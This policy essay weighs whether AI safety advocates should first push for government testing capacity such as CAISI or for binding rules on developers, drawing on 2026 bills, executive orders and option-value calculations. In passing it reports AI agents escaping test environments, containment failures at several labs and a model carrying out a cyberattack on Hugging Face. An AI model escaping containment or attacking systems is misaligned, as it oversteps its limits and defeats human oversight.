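# Government Capacity or Binding Rules: What AI Safety Advocates Should Seek First

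## Capacity, binding rules and the limits of political capital

AI safety advocates, who include nonprofit groups, researchers and some of the AI industry's own staff, try to persuade governments to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Those dangers include its use in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons, and the possibility that people lose control of AI systems that act on their own. Advocates mostly ask for standing capacity or binding rules. Standing capacity is whatever a government keeps ready for use, such as an office with a budget, engineers who can test a model, or legal means of getting information from companies. A national testing institute is one example. A binding rule is a legal duty on AI developers to take or refrain from some action, with a penalty for breach, such as a law against releasing a model before an independent safety check.

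Most advocates would like both capacity and binding rules. But the order matters, because they have few lobbyists, legislators have little time for any one subject, and a negotiator who wins a bigger testing office may have to give up a duty on developers. Britain put capacity first. In 2023 the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* treated understanding the risks of advanced AI as the first step, with a regulatory framework to follow from the findings. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee was still asking for the legislation, as the Society for Computers & Law reported in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

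### What counts as capacity

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is one of three offices that come up throughout the debate. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in 2025 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the fight over its legal status took place under the name CAISI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary testing agreements with developers among the office's main tasks.

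The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government that tests leading AI models before and after release. It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has no regulatory powers, so its access to models depends on the companies' cooperation.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models (those that can do many kinds of task) under the EU's AI Act. The Act puts legal duties on the developers of these models and provides for fines, so the office has rules to enforce, unlike CAISI or UK AISI.

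Standing capacity has three parts. The first is an office, which needs a legal basis, leaders, staff and money. CAISI's legal basis is weak because the executive branch created it and Congress has never formally authorized it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* pointed out. A later administration could therefore close it without asking Congress. Codifying the office would mean writing it into statute.

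CAISI's funding depends on two kinds of law. In the US Congress, an authorization establishes a programme and sets how much it may receive, but the programme can spend only what Congress appropriates in a separate law each year. H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would codify CAISI and authorize $20 million a year for it. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

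Estimates of CAISI's current budget differ. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy news outlet Transformer, put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press (2026), in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, put it at about eight times. The difference seems to come from a $10 million federal loan, spread over two years, that Transformer counted and the Associated Press did not.

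The second part is the means of obtaining information. The strongest form is an information power, which is legal authority to make a developer disclose facts about its models, tests or incidents. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has one. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Commons report behind the call for a bill, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. H.R. 9363 would leave the same gap in the United States. The June 2026 draft provides only for voluntary agreements, and it would bar every level of government from using what a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the activity that the information concerns.

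An information power belongs with capacity, even though it obliges developers to answer requests. They only have to provide information, they stay free to build and release what they like, and they have nothing to answer until an official decides to send a request.

Technical hiring is the third part, and perhaps the hardest to secure through legislation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the people CAISI needs for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, as FedScoop reported in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. H.R. 9363 would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the ordinary federal rules on hiring and pay, at salaries up to the vice president's. The office could have other staff beyond these 15. The Future of AI Innovation Act, a Senate bill to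 codify CAISI, would also widen federal hiring authority for AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

### What counts as a binding rule

A binding rule specifies who must act, what they must do or avoid, and the penalty for failing; without a penalty, it is a pledge. In September 2026, President Trump asked leading AI companies for what he called "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor them, the Associated Press reported. Even if the companies intend to comply, the pact is not a binding rule.

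The duty can also be much narrower than a headline suggests. The Great American AI Act, a draft House bill of June 2026, would require frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general AI models) to have a licensed outside auditor. As Transformer noted, it would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. A company could therefore comply fully without changing its models.

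### Two tests for sorting a measure

Most real proposals contain some of each, so the definitions alone do not sort them. Two questions do better:

1. What would a developer still have to do if the office's budget fell to zero?
2. What could the government still do if the legislature repealed the duty?

The binding part of a measure is what would remain if it lost its budget, and capacity is what would remain if the measure were repealed. The table shows the results of both tests for four measures.

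| Measure | With no budget, a developer would still have to | With the duty gone, the government could still | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, to codify CAISI | Do nothing: testing is voluntary | Do everything in the bill, which puts no duty on developers | Standing capacity |
| Law requiring published safety frameworks | Write and publish its framework | Read the frameworks already published | Between the two |
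| Mandatory government review before release | Submit the model, and perhaps wait | Test the models that developers offer | Binding rule that needs capacity |
| Licence requirement | Hold a licence that nobody is left to issue | Keep expert staff and their files, with no power to stop a developer | Binding rule that needs capacity |

The House bill denies the center's director any regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority, so it creates no duty that could be repealed.

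A law on published safety frameworks is harder to classify as either capacity or a binding rule. California and New York have both passed laws that require frontier developers to publish their policies for dealing with catastrophic risks, as Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance. On the budget test, such a law looks like a binding rule. The duty falls on the company, and it can outlast any AI office, because a state attorney general can notice a missing document without the help of machine-learning engineers. But the law produces information, which is one of the three parts of capacity. Repeal would deprive the government of a source of knowledge, but it would not lift a ban on any particular dangerous act, because the law never imposed one.

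How one classifies these laws affects the argument between the two camps. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid overregulating for now and to build the capacity to regulate later, partly because they think this is more politically realistic. Their examples of what is realistic include the California and New York laws. Someone who counts transparency requirements (duties to publish) as binding rules could cite the same laws as proof that binding rules can pass. Some of the disagreement over what to seek first is therefore about labels, and it helps to ask advocates on either side whether they count published frameworks as capacity or as binding rules.

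If a law requires review before release, its wording determines what happens when the reviewing office loses its funding. If developers must wait for the office to finish its review, no model can be released. If a model is approved automatically when the office misses a deadline, developers still file for review but nobody reads the filings. The United States has neither kind of mandatory review. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalized a voluntary testing framework the month before and had not made it public.

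A licence requirement bans an activity by default. Winter and Bullock, who oppose licensing, describe its strict form as a regime modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, under which companies could develop only systems already proven safe. An unfunded licensing office would keep out new entrants and leave existing licence holders alone, a result few supporters of licensing would want. Both measures are binding rules that work badly without staff to run them, while an office like CAISI can operate, if weakly, without a binding rule.

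### Where the scarcity comes from

Political capital is the limited stock of attention, goodwill, staff time and money that an advocate can spend on winning a measure. Winter and Bullock apply the term to governments, which they think should spend almost unlimited political capital on preparing for AI on the scale of the industrial revolution. Advocates have only a small stock, and they have to persuade those governments first.

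Committee time is the most visible part of political capital. In June 2026 the House Science Committee took up ten AI bills, including H.R. 9363, in a single markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Members offered seven amendments to the revised text of H.R. 9363 and withdrew four, including one that would have raised the authorization to $100 million a year and one that would have let the center hire as many technical experts as its mission required. Both came from the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte. Transformer reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that a House procedural rule capped the authorization at $20 million, so more lobbying of committee members would probably not have raised it.

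Staff time works much the same way on a smaller scale. If a group's two lobbyists spend an afternoon on a hiring clause, they can't spend it on a penalty clause. Goodwill also runs down, because a legislator who has taken a risk for a group on one vote has reason to hesitate on the next.

Concessions, which cost no money, can also help pass a bill that builds government capacity. The June draft of H.R. 9363 gives CAISI no enforcement powers, keeps developers' information away from regulators and ends the center's statutory basis five years after enactment. Limits like these make a bill easier to accept for members who dislike AI regulation. But advocates who agree to them to secure the office give up provisions that supporters of binding rules would have wanted to keep.

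### When the choice is real

Winter and Bullock suggest that people who want stricter regulation can support capacity-building now and keep campaigning for more. This works if the two campaigns draw on different resources, but not if both measures are in the same bill.

Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. As FedScoop described it, the draft would codify CAISI with $100 million a year for three years, require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. This last provision is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter, and it would last three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The California and New York framework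 laws would probably have been among those at risk.

Advocates had to accept or reject the office, the reporting requirement and preemption together, so they had to decide how many state duties a well-funded CAISI was worth. According to Transformer, the preemption clause was too broad for most Democrats, which all but ended the draft's chances in that Congress, and its sponsors turned to moving parts of it separately. The office then went forward in H.R. 9363 without preemption or mandatory incident reporting. The closest thing to mandatory reporting among the ten bills in the June markup was a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems.

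In other cases advocates don't have to choose, because the two measures don't draw on the same votes, hours or money. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that in October 2026 the British government used its annual budget to promise UK AISI a further £120 million. The Commons committee's call for a new law, with a regulator separate from UK AISI, came the following month, and that law needs parliamentary time in the next session. Nobody had to drop a duty on developers to get the £120 million. Similarly, a campaigner working on a state law in Sacramento uses up little of what a group in Washington needs to secure CAISI's funding, unless Congress brings preemption back and links the two again.

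Different organisations can also make different requests. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI, according to the Associated Press. When a company's lobbyists are already seeking support for CAISI, a safety group can assign its own staff to work on binding rules.

Separate organisations may still share a donor, and they all rely on the same news events to make their case. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. FedScoop reported that Obernolte cited the disclosure at a House hearing that week as proof that CAISI's mission was urgent. The incident would have supported equally well the case for a binding rule on how developers contain their models during tests.

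## The argument for building government capacity first

Campaigners could cite the Hugging Face attack in support of either an office or a rule, so they need some other reason to prefer one. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, makes the fullest case for the office. Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation that also advises governments, and Bullock works there. Their argument is based on option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information.

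### Four premises

In announcing the essay, Winter and Bullock listed four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, what dangers they will bring, or which measures would reduce the dangers and keep the benefits.
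3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so a government that waits for the technology to appear will start too late.

Advocates of building capacity first therefore argue that governments should start now on slow work, such as hiring engineers, and put off decisions they are likely to get wrong, such as detailed rules for systems nobody has built.

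The "radical" part is the spending. Winter and Bullock think a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing is still worth paying for, given what is at stake. According to Anthropic's Jack Clark (2026), in issue 456 of his newsletter *Import AI*, the preview copy of the essay had governments spending an "almost unlimited" amount, and the published version changed this to "an extraordinary amount". The only drawback that worries Winter and Bullock much is harm to innovation, and they think their own measures would cause very little.

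### Where the argument came from

Others had proposed parts of this policy before Winter and Bullock's essay. In April 2023 the AI company Anthropic called for more funding for NIST, arguing that better measurement of AI systems would make later regulation more effective. That July, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry of large AI models, so that the government would at least know which ones existed. Winter and Bullock ask for both a funded government office and a duty to report to it.

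Earlier writers also expressed versions of premise 2. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, recalled writing two years earlier that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. He then offered twelve policy ideas, so this kind of doubt need not lead to waiting. Clark was more cautious in a retrospective on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. In a passage reproduced in *gpt2 five years on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he preferred a few ideas that would be good in every future to a confident bet on one.

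The phrase "radical optionality" came from business strategy. Martin Reeves, Mihnea Moldoveanu and Adam Job used it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2023 to describe an approach for firms facing several unpredictable futures. By April 2025, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold had used it in a Harvard talk to describe a third option between "do nothing" and "regulate today".

### What Winter and Bullock recommend

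Their proposals fall into eight groups, and several would place legal duties on companies.

| Area | Proposal | Duty on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reports to the government, published safety policies and, later, audits | Yes |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report serious risks to a government office | Yes, a ban on retaliation |
| Information sharing | Secure channels between agencies and with allies; antitrust clearance for developers that share safety findings | No |
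| Flexible rules | Rules that take effect only when a set condition occurs; definitions that an agency can update | Once the condition occurs |
| Testing | A statute and more money for CAISI; support for independent testers | Unclear |
| Security | Voluntary standards against the theft of models | Only as a condition of federal grants and contracts |
| Hiring | Better pay, new hiring powers and a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies | No |
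| State laws | No broad preemption before a federal approach exists | Existing state duties stay |

The entry for testing is unclear. The essay's first American step is to codify and fund CAISI, but the summary on a preview of its website, also by Winter and Bullock, includes mandatory government testing.

So the position includes legal duties as well as government offices. A ban on retaliating against whistleblowers would work even if every AI official lost their budget, because a dismissed employee could still sue. Winter and Bullock oppose rules on how a developer builds a model or when it may release one, at least until the need is clear. They accept duties to disclose, because these place little burden on companies and help the government decide what to do next.

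LawAI has since pushed harder for disclosure. After AI agents repeatedly escaped their test environments, LawAI (2026) quoted Arnold calling for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious incidents and a government able to respond, all in place before the next major incident.

### How well the premises hold

Winter and Bullock argue that even a modest but real chance that transformative AI is close justifies very large spending, because the stakes are so high. They don't try to prove that it is close, and in a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) extended the period considered to about 15 years.

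But the same step can support binding rules. A small chance of averting a catastrophe would also justify an expensive duty on developers, unless the duty did comparable harm. Winter and Bullock think it could, because advanced AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and because research would continue in authoritarian states whatever democracies did. They also start from the view that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. The website preview listed a stronger premise, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh the risks. Someone who doubts this can accept all four published premises and still want strict rules soon.

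Premise 2, on uncertainty, has better evidence. Winter and Bullock's best example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending under $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The bill's threshold would have become outdated almost immediately. Winter and Bullock's solution is to let an agency set and update the definition of covered models, but a legislature could already do that in a binding rule. The example is therefore a stronger argument against rigid drafting than against acting early.

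Anthropic had the same trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that under a fixed list of requirements, most of the compliance effort would very likely go to things that hardly matter, while large risks would turn up that nobody had listed. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws first.

Amodei now thinks that stage is over, at least for some dangers. He was convinced mainly by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities showed him that the risks "are clearly here". He wants compulsory third-party testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail. Winter and Bullock cite the same model as a reason to protect whistleblowers. Amodei has a commercial interest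 in the design of any testing regime, and a company of Anthropic's size could probably bear the costs of testing more easily than a smaller rival, but he is also asking for limits on his own products. He still accepts part of the argument for waiting, since he would delay stricter measures until the dangers that call for them are nearer.

Some dangers are also better understood than others. A company should clearly contain an agent during a hacking test, even if nobody knows how a future system might seize power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI all disclosed serious containment failures in the summer of 2026, according to LawAI. A rule on containment would now address a known problem, even if other dangers remain uncertain.

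Premise 3, that some oversight will come, is the least controversial. Winter and Bullock defend it by comparison with nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would leave to the market. Even the Trump administration, which opposes compulsory licensing, issued an executive order in June 2026 for a voluntary framework, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The framework gives the government up to 30 days' early access to frontier models. But supporters of rules also expect oversight, so the premise is no reason to build the office first.

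Which to seek first depends most on premise 4, about lead times, and that premise can also favor seeking rules first. Suppose an office needs four years to hire its experts and set up secure testing. If transformative AI is ten years away, starting early is clearly worthwhile. If it is two years away, the office will be only half built when it is needed, and advocates might have done better to seek a rule that a court could apply without much technical help.

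Winter and Bullock acknowledge that substantive regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't say how many years away counts as imminent.

Passing laws is also slow. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in the United States in 2023. If advocates wait for the office's findings before they start on a rule, the legislature's delay comes on top of the office's. Winter and Bullock warn that governments will miss their chance if they start building capacity only when the risks are unmistakable, and waiting that long to draft a bill carries much the same risk.

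### Who decides that the time has come

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". They don't say who would make that judgement, and they set no threshold or deadline. Bullock concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough. A reader who replied to him on AI Frontiers, which published a shorter version of the argument, called deciding when to use the option to regulate "the harder problem".

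AI companies will lobby the people who decide. If the option has no expiry date, a government can always say that the evidence is not strong enough yet. Unpredictable Patterns' *Optionality, commitment and preparation* argues that organisations in general learn to avoid commitment when their leaders keep every option open. An office that has spent years studying AI and advising patience might find it hard to recommend a ban.

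Winter and Bullock's conditional rules offer a partial answer. A legislature could pass a duty now that takes effect only when some event occurs, which would settle the political fight in advance. An article on LawAI's site works out one version, an "automatability trigger", for a hypothetical export ban on dangerous models. The ban would begin a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an AI system could judge which models the ban covered, with error rates of at most 1% and at a price of at most $10,000 per model. The article acknowledges that nothing in the proposed text would force the Secretary to make the finding, so an administration hostile to regulation could block the ban by not making it.

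Advocates of building capacity first also understand why supporters of regulation distrust offers to regulate later. Those offers depend on future legislators, who can't be held to them. An agreed trigger for regulation would make the offers firmer, provided that someone other than opponents of regulation could activate it.

Even a government willing to act might not learn of the events that would justify acting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois arguably did not cover the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may therefore have disclosed it voluntarily. Better reporting laws could fix this, but until then the option to act depends partly on developers choosing to reveal such events.

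### The claim that capacity is politically realistic

For people who remain unconvinced, Winter and Bullock fall back on political realism. They say sweeping alternatives, such as a treaty against frontier AI development or a moratorium on building data centres, can't pass in the near future.

They are surely right about the treaty. But most binding rules under discussion are much milder, and some now have sponsors in both parties. In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, and the agency would have 30 days to review them, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could release the models if the government missed its deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)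 describes another bipartisan bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system.

Neither bill had become law by the end of November, and introducing a bill requires little of its sponsors. But the bills change the comparison between government capacity and binding rules. An argument that a worldwide ban won't pass does little to help a reader choose between a bigger CAISI and a compulsory 30-day review.

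### Objections and replies

One of the four objections Winter and Bullock answer is that officials with the power to regulate will be tempted to use it, wisely or not. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the measures they propose are too mild to be seriously abused. Clark agrees with all of their recommendations but doubts this reply. He notes that a determined government can often do far more with a power than its drafters imagined. He had made a similar point in his GPT-2 retrospective, writing that governments are slow to hand powers back.

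The essay itself gives a reason to share his doubt. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. If so, White House supervision is a weak safeguard, because the department answers to the president.

Another objection concerns democratic legitimacy. Agencies can move faster if they skip public consultation on new rules, or if Congress lets them write the details, but both reduce the public's say. Winter and Bullock accept the tension but reply that an unprepared government could end up doing something much less democratic, such as the crash programme predicted by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in which the United States suddenly bars private companies from the most advanced work and takes it over. The reply is reasonable, but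 it depends on a forecast of panic that no one can check in advance.

The two worries combine in the fear that a government might use its new capacity to entrench itself. Winter and Bullock concede the most on this point. They say they are "basically convinced" that the danger should limit what powers governments receive, and they left an expansion of emergency powers off their list for that reason. They suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that skill at testing models protects citizens without giving the state much new power over them. That seems plausible for a testing office, but it is less obvious for a large reserve of AI experts on call for emergencies, because a government could put them to other work.

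The last objection is that private bodies could do the job. Dean Ball has proposed private governance, and so have Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who would have the government license private regulators. Winter and Bullock support versions of this, but they point out that both proposals need a capable public office to supervise the private bodies. This is their most convincing reply, because it relies on what the rival proposals themselves require.

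Winter and Bullock also give reasons for a binding rule. They say that a consortium of companies can't force a member to follow its standards, and that trusting everyone to comply with so much money at stake would be reckless. They disagree with supporters of a binding rule only over when to pass it.

### A worked example of option value

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the timing depends on. Suppose AI poses one of two dangers, A or B, each with a probability of 50%. A rule designed for the actual danger averts a loss of 100, a rule designed for the other averts nothing, and either rule costs 10.

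If an advocate wins a rule now, they have to guess the type. The guess is right half the time, so the rule is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

If advocates win an office first, it costs 5. The office studies the danger and identifies its type correctly 90% of the time. The legislature then passes the matching rule in time with probability *p*. If it does, the rule averts an average of 90 in harm and costs 10, for a net benefit of 80. The expected net benefit of seeking the office first is therefore 80*p* − 5.

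Building capacity first is better when 80*p* − 5 is more than 40, so *p* must exceed 45/80, or about 56%. If the follow-up rule were certain to pass, the office would be worth 75, nearly twice as much as the early rule. The difference of 35 is the option value after subtracting the cost of the office. If *p* were 30%, the office would be worth 19, less than half as much as the early rule.

The threshold moves when the assumptions do:

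| Assumption | Rule now | Office first | *p* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 40 | 80*p* − 5 | 56% |
| The advocate is already 80% sure of the type | 70 | 80*p* − 5 | 94% |
| A broad rule averts 60 whichever type it is | 50 | 80*p* − 5 | 69% |
| The wrong rule costs 40 instead of 10 | 25 | 77*p* − 5 | 39% |

Two of these changes weaken the case for the office. Further study is of little use to someone who thinks the evidence already points to one danger, as Amodei does about cyberattacks, and it is less useful than before to someone who can write a rule that works reasonably well against either danger. The last change strengthens the argument of Winter and Bullock, whose main fear is that a mistaken rule would do lasting damage.

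The example also favors the early rule by treating it as certain to pass. If it has only a 50% chance of passing, it is worth 20, and the office needs a *p* of just over 31%. An advocate therefore has to compare the chance of passing a rule today with the chance of passing a better-informed one later, and an office that legislators trust may raise the chance of passing the later rule.

In practice *p* depends on several uncertain steps. The office has to find the answer before the danger arrives, the legislature has to act on it and, in the United States, the president has to sign the bill. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the chance of all three succeeding would be about 51%, below the original threshold.

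The US Congress elected in November 2026 illustrates the legislative step. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be very hard while Trump opposes binding rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also reports support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but calls the timing of any law uncertain.

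Those obstacles lower the chance of a binding rule equally this year and next. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and an office founded now could have its findings ready for a president more willing to sign one. Building capacity first therefore looks like the better choice for an advocate who expects the danger to come after that. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone who expects it in 2027, before the next president takes office.

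## The argument for binding rules first

An early date for the danger is one reason to want a binding rule before an office. Most people who want rules first also argue from how companies and legislatures behave. Their case comes down to four claims:

1. When safety and speed conflict, only a legal duty changes what a developer does.
2. Public attention to AI risk is brief, so advocates should spend it on whatever is hardest to win.
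3. An office without authority lets companies and legislators treat the problem as solved.
4. Enough is already known to write some rules.

Jason Green-Lowe, formerly of the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that drafted its own AI safety bill, presented much of this argument in 2025. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, presented parts of it in 2023.

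If the claims about conduct and knowledge are true, a rule is worth having. Whether it should come before an office depends on the two claims about politics, and the evidence for those is weaker.

### The executive order of June 2026

Much of the recent argument concerns the executive order on voluntary testing that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a signing planned for 21 May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead in AI, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed version allows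 up to 30.

The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
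4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

A developer can decline at any point. The order sets no penalty, and one clause provides that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under the order, so Congress could still make review mandatory.

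Someone who wants capacity first could count this as progress. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as voluntary in form but a significant piece of institution-building. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

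At a Washington event in November, Gottheimer again argued that voluntary testing can't replace mandatory review, MeriTalk reported. He said private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His preferred rule therefore depends on the NSA's expert staff, and in the same remarks he asked for more staff and money for the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. He wants government capacity too, but he doesn't want developers to be able to refuse review.

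### When safety costs a developer time

Green-Lowe argued that developers need a duty because executives who release a model early collect the profits, market share and prestige, while the public bears most of the harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. He compared this with cars sold without seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire, which were bad for society but made sense for their makers. He thought lawsuits correct the problem only a little, because most people who are harmed never sue and most of those who do get a small settlement or nothing.

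Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, examined responsible scaling policies, a voluntary alternative to binding rules. Under such a policy, a developer commits to testing its models for dangerous abilities and managing the risks as the models grow more capable. The policies of the time let a company break its commitments if, in its own judgment, a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. A company could therefore drop them in the middle of a race, when safety and speed conflict most. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* similarly argued that profit pressure can erode voluntary policies and that companies can break them without serious consequences.

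Some developers cooperate without being forced. Gottheimer himself pointed out that after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, responsible companies worked quickly with the government to protect vulnerable organisations. But he added that nobody can count on this always happening. A duty therefore matters most for the least careful developer, which is enough for the argument because a single careless company could cause the harm.

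A harder problem for supporters of rules is that a legal duty may not change what companies do either. Charlie Bullock, who wants capacity first, gives two examples in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a bare, general description of its safety practices, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois has passed a law that requires outside audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

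His remedy is a federal office that could set a minimum quality for the documents and license the auditors. That is a good argument against imposing duties with nobody to enforce them. It has less force against a simple prohibition, because a company barred from releasing a model before a review can't comply by writing a vague report. But even a prohibition fails if the fine is smaller than the profit from ignoring it.

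The government also has some power to compel developers without a new AI law. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, his administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether.

The episode supports the claim that legal force changes conduct, since a voluntary arrangement could not have guaranteed the same result. It also shows that officials could find that force in powers written for other purposes. Bullock objects that they appeared to be caught by surprise, relied on powers that may not legally stretch so far, and gave Anthropic no due process. A rule passed in advance would have given the company notice of what it had to do, and an office that had already examined the model might have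 spared officials the surprise. The episode is therefore a strong argument for acting earlier, but not for choosing one of these measures over the other.

### How long attention lasts

Just before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti described a "fleeting window of opportunity". Leading researchers and company heads had acknowledged the danger from AI, and polls showed support for regulation. AI was impressive enough to prompt action but not yet able to cause extinction. Only a few companies could build the most advanced models, because the computing hardware was expensive and concentrated in a few places.

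Green-Lowe gave an older example of how quickly attention can shift. In the summer of 2001, Congress was seriously considering a Patients' Bill of Rights, and President Bush was negotiating a guest worker programme with Mexico. After the attacks of 11 September, both dropped off the agenda, through no fault of the people who had campaigned for them.

Supporters of rules conclude that advocates should use a rare moment of public attention to pursue the measure that most needs it. Green-Lowe counted 299 federal lobbyists working in 2024 for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon. Many mainly handle other subjects, such as copyright and electricity, but at least one will notice an AI safety bill. Companies have less reason to fight a bigger testing office, and OpenAI has asked for one. A bill to expand the office might therefore pass in an ordinary year, while a bill imposing a duty on developers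 would probably pass only if voters were paying attention.

Difficulty alone is a poor guide, though, because the best use of a window depends on how much the attention helps each proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that an office is worth 40 and a rule 100. In a quiet year, the office has a 50% chance of passing and the rule 5%. During a window, advocates can raise the office's chance to 80% or the rule's to 25%, but not both. Pushing for the office adds 0.3 × 40 = 12 in expected value, and pushing for the rule adds 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the rule is the better use of the window. If the window raised the rule's chance only to 15%, pushing for it would add 10, and advocates should ask for the office.

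Windows also reopen, so an advocate who misses one will probably get another. After the one Miotti described closed without a federal safety rule for frontier models, the Mythos announcement opened another in April 2026, and the attack on Hugging Face gave legislators a further reason to act that July. But Congress has not passed such a rule in any of these windows, which suggests that attention is necessary but far from sufficient.

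Asking for the hardest measure also risks a public defeat. The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued that when even California rejects a fairly modest AI safety bill, policymakers elsewhere may conclude that the case for such laws is weak. Green-Lowe replied that any serious bill draws opposition, so waiting doesn't avoid it. He added that advocates who warn of disaster for years without proposing a law start to look insincere, and that they can learn to win only by practising.

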